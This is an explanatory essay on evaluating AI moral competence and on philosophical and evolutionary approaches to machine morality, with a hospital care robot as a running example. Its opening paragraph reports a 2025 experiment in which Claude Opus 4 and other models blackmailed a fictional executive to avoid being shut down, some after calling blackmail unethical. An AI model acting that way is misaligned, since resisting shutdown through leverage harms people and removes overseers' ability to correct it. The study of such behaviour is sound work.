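A model can also judge an action wrong and still take it. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an experiment in which 16 models from several developers each controlled a fictional company's e-mail. In one scenario, the e-mails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway. A questionnaire that tested only their moral judgments would not detect this. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and all of these models now have successors, so the results don't show how often current systems misbehave.

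Comparing human and machine conduct fairly is difficult because people judge one another partly by intention. A nurse who gives the wrong tablet by mistake has done something different from one who does it on purpose, even if the patient suffers equally. It is unclear what would count as a robot's intention, so a test that scores both humans and robots on intention may be measuring two different things.

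Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, propose a measure that works for both people and machines. Someone with a moral motive should keep doing the right thing even as it requires more personal sacrifice, so researchers can increase the sacrifice and see when the person stops. When they tested reinforcement-learning agents, those whose rewards included the welfare of others were less sensitive to the sacrifice required than more self-interested ones.

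Suppose that in the helping game an agent's reward is its own payoff plus k times its partner's, and helping gives the partner 3 points. The agent will help until it has to give up more than 3k points, which is 1.5 points if k is 1/2 and 3 points if k is 1. If the agent gains nothing else by helping, its stopping point shows how much weight it gives its partner. An entirely selfish agent would also stop at 1.5 if helping earned it a reputation worth 1.5 points, so the researchers would have to make some of the choices anonymous to tell the two apart.

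### Performance, competence and the functionalist reply

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral features of a situation, and a model used around the world will have users with different moral views. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend tests designed to disprove a model's apparent competence as well as tests designed to confirm it.

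One could test the care robot with pairs of refusals that differ in a single relevant fact. In one case the patient understands what the drug does, and in the other a fever has confused her. Suppose the robot ought to accept the first refusal and call a doctor about the second. A robot that accepts every refusal gets half of the cases right, but it scores zero if it earns a point only for getting both cases in a pair right. Other pairs could differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, and the robot's answer should stay the same.

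There is evidence that well-prepared scenarios overstate language models' moral competence. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise existing tests for relying on ready-made cases in which the moral features are already obvious. They compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, scoring abilities such as picking out the relevant features and noticing missing information. The models generally did better than ordinary people on standard cases, but several did significantly worse when the researchers mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. A real patient's notes are more like these mixed cases. In *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) likewise evaluate a model's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

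In *Black Box Deployed* (2025), the philosopher Matthew Brophy argues that hospitals and other users do not need proof that a language model has moral understanding, and he assumes that it has none. He considers a system fit to deploy if it reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do, responds to morally relevant factors, accepts correction, and gives explanations that satisfy the people affected. He develops these conditions into ten criteria, including sensitivity to context, resilience when someone tries to mislead the system, and *corrigibility*, its readiness to change in response to feedback. He leaves responsibility with the designers, companies and regulators, and sets aside the question of whether the system is a moral agent.

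People trust most experts because of their record, not their motives. A patient rarely knows why her surgeon cares about doing well, but she can reasonably rely on a long record of successful operations. A machine's explanations are a weaker basis for trust. Brophy accepts that a model may make up its reasons after it has chosen, as people sometimes do, and thinks such reasons can still be good enough to justify the choice. But if the stated reason played no part in the decision, it doesn't help anyone predict the next decision. A robot might say that it left a patient alone out of respect for her wishes, and then pester her neighbour, who had refused just as firmly.

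Brophy and Haas's group disagree less than they first appear to. Brophy requires reliable behaviour, and a record on familiar cases is good evidence of reliability only for similar cases. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of Haas's co-authors works, the group considers competence likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A functionalist can accept that without valuing competence for its own sake, and would still want the paired refusals and the buried details because they show how the robot will behave in new cases. Brophy concedes that current tools cannot guarantee the qualities on his list.

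### Where human answers still help

Human answers are most useful as a reference where nearly everyone agrees. Suppose that almost every nurse would make the same choice in 70 of 100 refusals, and that nurses are split on the other 30. Robot X sides with the majority in 65 of the clear cases and 28 of the disputed ones, or 93 in total. Robot Y does so in all 70 clear cases and 18 of the disputed ones, or 88 in total. X scores higher, but it has made five choices that almost every nurse would call a mistake, while Y has departed from the majority only where nurses disagree. A hospital would do better to count the clear cases separately. For the disputed ones, it could check whether the robot either gives reasons that nurses on both sides recognise or calls a nurse.

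Near-unanimous agreement doesn't prove that people are right, as the doctors of 1900 show. But when a robot disagrees with a nearly unanimous human judgment, someone should find out why before the robot is used with patients.

Comparing a machine's answers with people's can also expose faults that have little to do with who is right. The bias towards "no" stood out partly because people who answered the same questions did not share it. A hospital may also want to know how far a robot's judgments differ from its patients', even if the robot's are better, because patients who find them strange may stop accepting the robot's help. For that purpose, the full spread of human answers is more useful than the majority view, since the robot also has to help patients who hold minority views.

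None of this supports ranking models' ethics by how closely their moral judgments match the average person's. A model could rank higher by favoring inaction more often or by giving less weight to the welfare of strangers.

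## Whether moral capacity can exist in a machine

Some philosophers think a robot could pass every behavioural test and still have no moral capacity. Their view, known as the transfer objection, is that moral capacity depends on features of living things, such as emotions or a body that can die, so engineers cannot reproduce it in a machine. They disagree about which feature matters and what a machine would lack without it.

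Three things might fail to transfer from humans to machines. Moral *behaviour* is doing what a good agent would do. Moral *understanding* is grasping why that is the right thing to do. *Standing* as a responsible agent means that others can fairly praise or blame the agent for its actions. Suppose the care robot stops reminding a patient who has decided not to take her drug. It has behaved well, but it understands why only if it grasps that the decision is hers. If it hid the drug in her yoghurt instead, she could fairly blame the robot itself, and not just its makers, only if it had standing.

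A machine might have one moral capacity without having others. According to *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020), the Andersons think that a machine would need intentionality and free will to be responsible for its actions, but could do the right thing and justify it by citing an acceptable principle without having either.

### Emotions and a living body

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey thinks that moral agency requires emotions and that emotions require a living body. Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, considers the reasons for treating humans, and not robots, as responsible. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

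1. Nothing can be an explicit moral agent without emotions towards others, such as sympathy, resentment and shame.
2. Only something with a living, biological body can have such emotions.
3. Robots cannot have a living, biological body.
4. So robots cannot be explicit moral agents.

Danaher points out that the argument is about emotions and involves biology only by assuming that emotions need it. He sees no necessary connection between the two. Biologists once thought that a vital force separated living things from dead matter, but they gave up the idea as they learned that organisms are extremely complicated biochemical machines. If a biochemical machine can feel shame, it is hard to see why another kind of machine could not.

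A defender of Sharkey need not believe in a vital force, however. A stomach is a biochemical machine too, but a computer simulation of one cannot digest food. Emotions might be like digestion, since fear involves hormones and a racing heart as well as information about danger. But if the chemistry is what matters, engineers might one day build a robot that has it, which would cast doubt on the claim that robots cannot have the right sort of body.

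Explicit agents, as Moor defines them, do not need emotions, because the Andersons' robot can resolve conflicts between duties without feeling anything. It is more plausible that a machine needs emotions for standing, because people who blame someone usually want her to feel sorry, and an apology without regret seems hollow.

Research on psychopathy might also support Sharkey. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) from affective empathy (feeling it too). In her account, psychopaths have a lot of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people show the opposite pattern. She concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests instead that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fall short of agency because they are poor at governing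 themselves by reason. Psychopaths and autistic people also vary too much within each group for a comparison of typical cases to settle what agency requires.

In a later paper, Sharkey complains that people call robots "moral" when they often mean only that the robots are safe. She thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence than to keep trying to make them ethical. That advice does not depend on whether emotions need a living body, so someone who expects robots to have moral emotions one day could still want a nurse to step in whenever a patient refuses a tablet until then.

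### Being alive

Other philosophers make life itself a condition of moral agency. *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2012) also requires a moral agent to have a suitable body, belong to a community with a shared morality, be aware of itself, have sophisticated concepts, and be able to communicate its moral agency to others.

They define life as autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually regenerates the parts that carry them out and creates its own boundary. A living cell, for example, makes the enzymes that run it and the membrane that holds it together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

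One can put the argument from life to morality like this:

1. A moral agent's actions must mean something to it.
2. Actions can mean something only to a system for which some outcomes are good and others bad.
3. Outcomes are good or bad for a system only if it is alive and has to keep itself going.
4. So only living systems can be moral agents.

This excludes today's robots, since people build, charge and repair them, but not every possible machine. Maturana and Varela themselves called organisms machines and thought that their organisation, not their material, makes them alive. Parthemore and Whitby accept that a moral agent need not be biological in the usual sense or have evolved naturally.

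In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots something like homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature within the limits it needs to survive. Damasio has long argued that organisms sense through feelings how well this regulation is working. He and Man suggested building the robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that they could detect damage to themselves and would have to avoid it. Such a robot might develop something like feelings, and its goals would be its own. It could regulate itself without producing its own parts, so it might still not be alive by Maturana and Varela's definition.

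A robot with something to lose could at least make sacrifices. Suppose its battery is low, and helping a patient before recharging carries a 30 per cent chance of permanent damage. If avoiding that damage is worth 10 units to the robot, its expected loss from helping is 3 units, and it will help only if it values helping more than that. Mao and colleagues use this kind of trade-off to measure moral motivation. But the same self-concern gives the robot a reason to leave the patient waiting, which is partly why Bryson saw no good reason to build machines that fear injury.

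Self-preservation is not enough for morality, since bacteria preserve themselves too. It may not be necessary either. A dying woman who no longer wants to live may still care what happens to her daughter, though caring does not help the woman survive. Someone who thinks self-preservation is necessary could reply that she can care about her daughter only because she is a living creature. Being alive may explain how she came to care about anything, but it does not show that a machine could not come to care in some other way.

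### Consciousness

Philosophers distinguish *phenomenal* consciousness from *access* consciousness, and the dispute about moral agency concerns the first. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. It is access conscious if its content is available for memory, reasoning and action. A robot that records a patient's refusal and uses the record later has something like access consciousness of the refusal, whether or not it feels anything.

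Himma argued in 2009 that the deliberation and understanding a moral agent needs both require consciousness. In 2021, the philosopher Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly like a human but feels nothing. Véliz thinks that an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to understand what it means to hurt someone, and that it must feel the pull of moral reasons in order to respond to them. Their shared argument is roughly this:

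1. A moral agent must understand moral reasons and be able to act on them.
2. Nothing can do this unless it is conscious.
3. Machines are not conscious.
4. So machines are not moral agents.

One way to resist the argument is to require less of a moral agent. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent need only interact with its surroundings, change its own state without immediate outside influence, and adapt how it does so. The care robot could easily meet those conditions, but perhaps a spam filter could too. Semler keeps the more demanding conditions and argues that an agent could meet them without consciousness. She imagines a team building a robot with every capacity they can give it except consciousness, and considers whether the robot would lack anything a moral agent needs.

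A machine with moral capacity would need to be able to act, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People have many of these states without feeling anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport when she goes there, without the belief feeling like anything. She can also want a pen to write with and feel no longing for it.

It would also need *moral concepts*, including some concept of pain. Semler says that people think about other people's pain without feeling it. A robot could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody fully grasps moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours by the light's frequency. She could infer most of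 what sighted people infer about colour, but would not grasp why some colours seem calming. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red, and that she could learn which colours calm people and why.

*Responding to moral reasons* involves noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason, and deciding accordingly. Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take a tablet, and she refuses because the last one made her ill. The robot notices this, treats it as a reason not to remind her again, and stops. It would have reminded her again if she had just forgotten. Véliz would say that the robot does not feel moved by the reason. Semler answers that people sometimes make moral decisions without such feelings, and that feelings can also lead people to decide wrongly.

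For *moral understanding*, Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these seems to require feeling. People can also understand the moral importance of an experience they haven't had. For example, they can see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what an octopus's pain is like.

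The octopus example supports Semler's argument less than it seems to. People know from their own experience that pain can be bad, and they extend this knowledge to octopuses. A robot that had never felt anything could observe that octopuses move away from harmful things, but a robot vacuum cleaner also moves away from stairs. To know that only the octopus suffers, the robot would have to rely on what conscious creatures had told it. That might be enough, since people learn most of what they know from others. But with only second-hand understanding, the robot could make serious mistakes in cases nobody had described.

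Semler acknowledges that her examples involve people who have felt *something*, whereas Véliz claims only that some minimum of experience is necessary. No existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so Semler's case is partly speculative. She thinks that defenders of the requirement now have to explain what the missing feeling would add. Pointing out that every known moral agent is conscious is not enough, just as observing that birds flap their wings did not show that flight requires flapping.

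Véliz also thinks that consciousness motivates people to act well, because they imagine the pleasure or pain they might cause. Semler replies that people sometimes do the right thing because it is right, whatever they expect to feel. A robot that felt nothing could still want others to be well off, in the sense that this goal guided its actions. It might have fewer selfish desires, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

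Standing is harder to establish without consciousness. Semler imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She finds it unclear why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible, but accepts that this will not convince those who think responsibility depends on emotions such as resentment and remorse. There is little point in blaming a zombie if the purpose of blame is to make a wrongdoer feel the wrong she has done, but blame could work perfectly well if the purpose is to get the zombie to recognise its mistake and behave differently.

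The premise that machines are not conscious is also uncertain. Himma himself allows that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious. The philosopher Steve Torrance thinks only organic beings could be, but according to Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* (2020), even he thinks people could build explicit ethical agents that lack consciousness. He therefore doubts that machines can have full moral agency, but not that they can make useful moral judgments.

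Behdadi and Munthe describe another approach, which the philosopher Linda Johansson proposed in 2010. Because people can judge one another's minds only by what they observe, she thinks they should treat a machine that shows the usual signs of the relevant mental states as if it had them. This argument was more persuasive before chatbots, because a program that has learned from what millions of people have written about pain can describe pain very well whether or not it feels any.

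Behdadi and Munthe add that it may be better to include some machines that are not moral agents than to exclude some that are. But including them risks letting their makers escape blame, which was Bryson's worry.

### Whether ethics is too personal for machines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2020 that machines cannot be moral because ethics is more personal than most people in machine ethics assume. *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) summarises his argument and replies to it. For Sparrow, who draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, the right answer to a dilemma may depend on who faces it, what they care about and what they have been through, so ethics is not a fixed set of rules that anyone can apply. He also considers remorse essential to moral agency.

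Unlike the others, this objection casts doubt on a machine's moral behaviour as well as its understanding and standing. If the right choice depends partly on who is choosing, a machine may have no correct answer to copy. For example, if a daughter has to decide whether to forgive her dying mother, nobody else's decision would count as forgiveness from her.

Sparrow imagines a man called Adam who has to make an end-of-life decision for his father. Adam is torn, so he consults an ethical advice app. Most people would probably think he should not hand over a decision like this. In Gogoshin's version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam knew his father better than anyone else, but he is too distressed to decide, and time is running out. He asks Hal what would best fit his own values and his father's, and accepts that he is still responsible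 for the decision. Gogoshin thinks Adam does nothing wrong in this version.

Hal's usefulness in the new story does not make it a moral agent, and Gogoshin concedes that Hal may have no values of its own. Predicting what Adam would choose is different from advising him well. If Adam tends to put off painful decisions, Hal will predict that he would keep his father on the machine for another week, and may present this as what Adam's values require.

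Gogoshin compares good advice to a moral message on a tea towel, which can change how someone lives even if its author only wanted to sell tea towels. The comparison shows that useful moral advice doesn't have to come from someone whose life we admire. Since a tea towel can provide such advice, providing it is also poor evidence of moral agency.

Gogoshin has a better reply about motivation. Most wrongdoing comes less from hard dilemmas than from selfishness, impulsiveness, inattention and weakness of will. A machine that could work out the right thing to do might do it more reliably than a person. People need remorse partly because they often fail to do the right thing, and they trust others who can feel it. Perhaps a machine could recognise what matters morally, and respond to it, without remorse. That would help with behaviour and possibly with understanding, but a patient whom the machine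 had wronged might still feel that its apology lacked something.

### The Aristotelian objection

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, argue that machines do not act in the sense that matters for ethics. Aristotle distinguished production (*poiesis*) from action (*praxis*). Production aims at something outside the activity. A shoemaker aims to make a shoe, and people judge her skill by it. Action is good or bad in itself and makes the person who does it better or worse. For Sison and Redín, a machine can only produce results, so it can be useful or useless, but not good or evil.

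Their argument depends on Aristotle's account of voluntary action:

1. Moral agents perform voluntary actions.
2. A voluntary action originates in the agent, who knows what she is doing and why.
3. A machine's goals, instructions and power all come from outside, and it understands none of them.
4. So a machine cannot perform voluntary actions, and is not a moral agent.

Sison and Redín add that voluntary action belongs to rational life, which has a particular biological and psychological basis. They judge an action by the agent's intention and the circumstances as well as by what she does. If a machine has no intentions, it can at most imitate the outward part of a good action.

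Behdadi and Munthe discuss a common reply to arguments of this kind, which is that human goals also come from outside, since people get their genes from their parents and many of their values from their upbringing. If this disqualifies machines, it should disqualify people too. Sison and Redín could answer that people can question the goals they were brought up with, whereas a machine can only choose the means to goals that others have set.

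That is a real difference between a person and the Andersons' robot, but perhaps not between people and every possible machine. Aristotle said that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. A robot with the general aim of looking after its patients would also have to work out what looking after them involves, including whether it means respecting a refusal. Sison and Redín object that a machine can never depart from its algorithm. But a learning machine's algorithm does not specify each choice, and people cannot depart from the workings of their own brains either.

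Sison and Redín are more convincing when they say that moral agency covers the whole of life. A robot that deals only with medication does not become a good agent by doing that well, just as a person does not become good by playing chess well. Formosa and Ryan, whose defence of moral machines Sison and Redín criticise, distinguish machines that can handle moral problems in one area from those that could do so in almost any situation. They consider the first kind sufficient for many purposes. A care home that wants a robot to respond properly when residents refuse medication does not need it to know when to lie to a friend.

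### A machine with a different morality

Even if all these objections fail and engineers build a machine with moral understanding and perhaps moral emotions, it might not arrive at human morality. Semler points out that an agent without consciousness would never have suffered, been angry at injustice or enjoyed doing the right thing. It would learn moral concepts and make moral judgments on a very different basis from people.

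A conscious machine could differ too, because its life would be different. Human morality deals with creatures that grow old, have children, and cannot make copies of themselves. Suppose a care robot promises a patient not to mention her tablets before lunch, and an exact copy of the robot then takes over the shift. The copy may remember making the promise, although it did not exist at the time. People have no settled view on whether the copy would break a promise by mentioning the tablets at eleven. A machine might also feel little guilt about destroying another machine that had a recent backup, but extending that attitude to people would be a serious mistake.

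Whether machines and people would agree on moral questions depends partly on metaethics. If moral realism is true, two careful reasoners might accept the same moral claims, though they might also both be wrong. If Street is right that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, a machine with different attitudes could be consistent and well informed yet permanently disagree with humans. People would therefore still need to check how a machine with moral capacity uses it.

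### What the objections mean for a human benchmark

The objections exclude different machines, and most of them leave moral behaviour alone:

| Objection | What it denies to machines | Which machines might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions need a living body | Understanding or standing | Those with a body of the right kind |
| A moral agent must be alive | Understanding and standing | Those that produce and maintain themselves |
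| A moral agent must be conscious | Understanding and standing | Conscious ones |
| Ethics is too personal | Understanding, standing and some behaviour | Perhaps those that could feel remorse |
| Machines produce but do not act | Understanding and standing | Perhaps none |

If one of the objections is right about every machine that anyone could build, all of them would fail a threshold test based on the missing capacity. That result might be correct about which things are moral agents, but it would not help a hospital choose between a robot that calls doctors about vitamins and one that keeps quiet about insulin, whereas a behavioural score still could.

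Human capacities could also remain useful as design targets. An engineer who thinks machines can never feel sympathy could still try to copy part of what sympathy does, such as drawing attention to someone in distress.

If the objections fail and machines can have moral capacity, they don't necessarily need the human version. If Semler is right, a robot without feelings could be a moral agent, and a threshold that required it to feel guilt would wrongly exclude it. Guilt might even make a robot worse at its job, for example if it felt guilty every time a patient refused and started avoiding the patients who refused most often.

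### Replacing the question about agency

Behdadi and Munthe think that philosophers should stop asking which conditions make something a moral agent and whether machines meet them. Participants in that debate often mean different things by "moral agent", so some of them disagree less than they think, and their answers do little to guide practical decisions. Behdadi and Munthe would instead ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally require moral agency, such as making decisions about patients or answering for mistakes.

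For the care robot, this raises questions that a hospital can start working on. May the robot decide alone when to stop reminding a patient? Who hears the patient's complaint if it stops too early? Who pays if she is harmed? The hospital might answer differently for vitamins than for insulin, even though whether the robot is an agent doesn't change between the two.

Responsibility is the most difficult of these matters. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* that can arise when a machine learns to behave in ways its maker could not have predicted. It may then seem unfair to blame the maker and pointless to blame the machine. Behdadi and Munthe discuss proposals to share responsibility among designers, users and investors, either by agreement or because a regulator requires it. The manufacturer of a hospital robot could agree in advance to take responsibility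 for what the robot learns, while the hospital takes responsibility for where it uses the robot.

Such an agreement can settle who pays compensation, but it cannot make someone deserve blame for something she did not do and could not have foreseen. People who think blame should be deserved may therefore feel that the gap remains. Patients might care less about this than about getting compensation and preventing a repeat of the mistake.

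The practical approach has its own difficulty, which Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. A rule that keeps machines out of a practice may also keep out some people who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include them may let in some machines. Suppose a hospital allowed only those who can explain their reasons to take part in treatment decisions. A man who had lost his speech after a stroke might fail this test while a chatbot passed it. The hospital could say that only humans may take part, but it would then need to explain why being human matters, and the answer would probably mention consciousness or the ability to suffer.

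So the old questions still matter in some cases. Whether it would be cruel to punish a robot, for example, depends on whether it can feel anything. But a hospital can require a nurse to approve a robot's decisions about insulin without first settling whether the robot can feel.

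## Evolving moral behaviour in machines

Engineers could try to give machines moral capacities by repeating the process that produced them in humans, instead of copying the result. They would let many programs compete, keep those that do best, and see whether anything like morality appears. Researchers have tried this with simple strategies, neural networks, small robots and language models.

### A simulation step by step

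In the repeated helping game, a player who helps loses 1 point and the partner gains 3, and after each round the two players have an even chance of meeting again. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 programs, 800 are reciprocators, which help first and then copy their partner's last move, and 200 are defectors, which never help.

Every program plays every other. Two reciprocators earn 4 points each. A defector earns 3 points against a reciprocator, who loses 1, and two defectors earn nothing. When 80% of the programs are reciprocators and 20% are defectors, a reciprocator averages 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.0 points per game, and a defector averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

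The computer then picks two programs at random, a learner and a model. The learner adopts the model's strategy with

probability = 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

where the payoff difference is the model's average payoff minus the learner's, and β sets how much payoffs matter. If β is 0, the learner tosses a coin. If β is very large, it nearly always copies a better-paid model and hardly ever a worse-paid one. With β = 1 and a difference of 1, the probability is about 0.73.

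Reciprocators in this population earn 0.6 more than defectors, so with β = 1 a defector copies a reciprocator with probability 0.65, and a reciprocator copies a defector with probability 0.35. About 10 per cent of draws turn a defector into a reciprocator, and about 6 per cent turn a reciprocator into a defector. After 1,000 draws there will be roughly 45 more reciprocators. If the population had started with only 400 reciprocators, defectors would have earned more and spread instead.

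The last ingredient is mutation. Once in every hundred draws, say, the learner ignores the model and adopts a strategy at random. Suppose one available strategy is to help unconditionally. When there are no defectors, unconditional helpers earn 4 points, just like reciprocators, so imitation does not eliminate them and their numbers drift. But a defector can earn 6 points against an unconditional helper over an average of two rounds. Once such helpers make up more than a third of the population, a new defector earns more than 4 points, and cooperation may collapse.

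### Adding commitment, forgiveness and guilt

In *Evolutionary Machine Ethics Synopsis*, Han and Pereira review simulations of this kind, in which they and their colleagues gave some programs extra abilities and looked at whether cooperation spread. One ability was recognising a partner's intentions from its past behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is much like the helping game, programs with this ability did better than programs that copy their partner's last move, even when players made mistakes and recognising intentions lowered a program's score.

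Another ability was to propose a commitment before playing. The proposer pays to arrange the deal, and anyone who accepts and then fails to help owes compensation. Proposers became common, even in games played only once, if the cost of arranging the deal was low enough relative to the benefit of cooperation and the compensation was high enough. Raising the compensation beyond roughly the arrangement cost plus the benefit made no difference. In the helping game, if arranging a deal costs 0.5 points, that limit is 3.5. A cheat then gains 3 points but owes 3.5, so cheating loses points. Han and Pereira conclude that contracts do not need extreme penalties for small breaches.

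Punishment can reach players who avoid commitments by refusing to sign them. Combining the two produced more cooperation than either did alone. Commitment also helped with a problem in models of punishment, where defectors can punish cooperators. Proposers limited these antisocial punishers, and players who punished only defectors could then take over because they did not give up any of their payoff to arrange deals.

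In longer relationships, the most successful programs proposed a commitment, kept it, and took revenge by refusing all further help if the partner broke it. Forgiveness did better than revenge only when the partner apologised with enough compensation. If the compensation was too small, fake committers could defect and apologise indefinitely, and cooperation was lower than with revenge alone.

In 2017, Pereira, Han and two colleagues published a model of guilt. A guilt-prone program counts its own defections and takes a penalty to relieve its guilt when the count reaches a threshold. Programs that did this regardless of what their partners were like lost out to programs without guilt. Cooperation could thrive when a program relieved its guilt only if a defecting partner did so too.

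This result helps explain when guilt can survive, though "guilt" here means a counter and a fine. It also gives engineers a reason to be careful about copying the form of guilt that survives. For example, a care robot whose guilt depended on the other party's guilt would have no reason to make amends to a patient with dementia who had hit it without remorse.

The researchers also wrote all the strategies themselves, including those involving apology and promises. Selection only determined which strategies became common. In their earlier survey, Pereira and Saptawijaya describe the agents in basic models of this kind as simple-minded and limited to a predetermined set of actions. They hope to enable such agents to reason about what is permissible, and have modelled that reasoning separately with logic programs.

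### Networks evolved on human judgments

Designers can also use evolution to search for a machine whose behaviour nobody has written in advance. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean (2017) propose an artificial moral agent that learns patterns from data about human behaviour instead of following rules. They compare this to virtue ethics, in which a person becomes good by developing the right dispositions, and to moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles.

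The agent would combine neural networks with evolutionary computation. Their related paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, favours neuroevolution. A computer tests a population of networks on the same cases, then copies the best performers with small random changes. In NEAT, a well-known version, these changes can add nodes and connections as well as alter the strength of existing connections, so the networks can grow more complex over the generations.

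For the care robot, the cases might be 100 refusals for which people have labelled insisting as right, wrong or neutral. A network that matches 80 of the labels would leave more descendants than one that matches 70. After many generations, the best network might match 95, and researchers could then test it on new refusals.

Howard and Muntean show how someone might build such an agent and work through an example based on Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, which has too few places for everyone in the water. They do not show that the agent acquires moral competence. They write only that it is "supposedly able" to behave consistently with its training data in a new situation. They also assess the extension to NEAT only briefly.

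The proposal also reproduces less of human evolution than it seems to. It selects networks for agreeing with human data, whereas early humans were not selected for agreeing with a table of correct moral answers. Evolution in the proposed system is just a way to find a network that fits the data. If the people who labelled the refusals were too quick to override elderly patients, the fittest network would also override them too quickly.

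### Language models that inherit strategies

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let language models write the strategies. Each run began with 12 agents based on the same model, each with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents were paired, and one agent in each pair could give any share of its resources to the other, which received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so a giver could benefit only through its reputation. The giver could see what its partner had last given, what that partner's previous partner had given, and so on, up to three rounds back.

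The half of the agents with the most resources went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. In its best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation. In GPT-4o's best run it fell by 1.65 per cent per generation, and Gemini 1.5 Flash made small gains that were often followed by a sharp fall. The strategies also became more elaborate. A first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start by giving 20 per cent, and a tenth-generation agent planned to start with 6 per cent. The corresponding Claude agents started at 40 and 62 per cent, and the later one had detailed rules for giving less to ungenerous agents.

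Even Claude failed in two of five runs. The first generation in those runs gave 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that mutual defection is inevitable below some threshold of initial giving, much as reciprocators do well only when they are common enough, but five runs are too few to establish this.

When agents could also give up some of their own resources to destroy some of a partner's, groups of Claude agents became richer. Groups of Gemini agents became much poorer, because they punished partners in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude agents. So punishment, which often helps people cooperate, can harm a population that overuses it.

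The experiment does not show how much selection contributed to changes in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each model tends to change strategies in one direction, generosity could rise or fall even if the survivors were chosen at random. The models had also been trained on a vast amount of human writing, some of it presumably about reciprocity and reputation, so they started with the products of human moral evolution. Models from 2024 may also be a poor guide to how current ones would behave.

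*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes language-model agents that propose norms in ordinary language, observe one another's results and vote on which norm to adopt, a setting further from biological inheritance. The model's existing tendencies, the wording of its instructions and the vote all affect whether a norm that benefits the group emerges.

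*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the control that Vallinder and Hughes lacked. In the study, 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. An agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by the five most profitable agents.

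In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers cost nothing but each token of output, a word or part of a word, cost 1 unit. In the control condition there was no money, and the computer replaced two agents at random each round. The results, averaged over ten runs of each condition, were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
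|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy also rose in the control, perhaps because rewording tended to make prompts more elaborate, although the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. Compared with the control, selection accounts for the changes in accuracy in both markets and for the fall in tokens, but not clearly for the rise in tokens.

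Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote less also did less of the working, not because any agent was paid to get sums wrong. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they cannot have been deliberately trying to save money. Something similar could happen to care robots outside an experiment. If homes keep whichever model is cheapest to run, and reasoning about why a patient refused takes computing time, the models that do the least of this reasoning may spread most widely.

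### Gudmunsen's case for evolving moral agents

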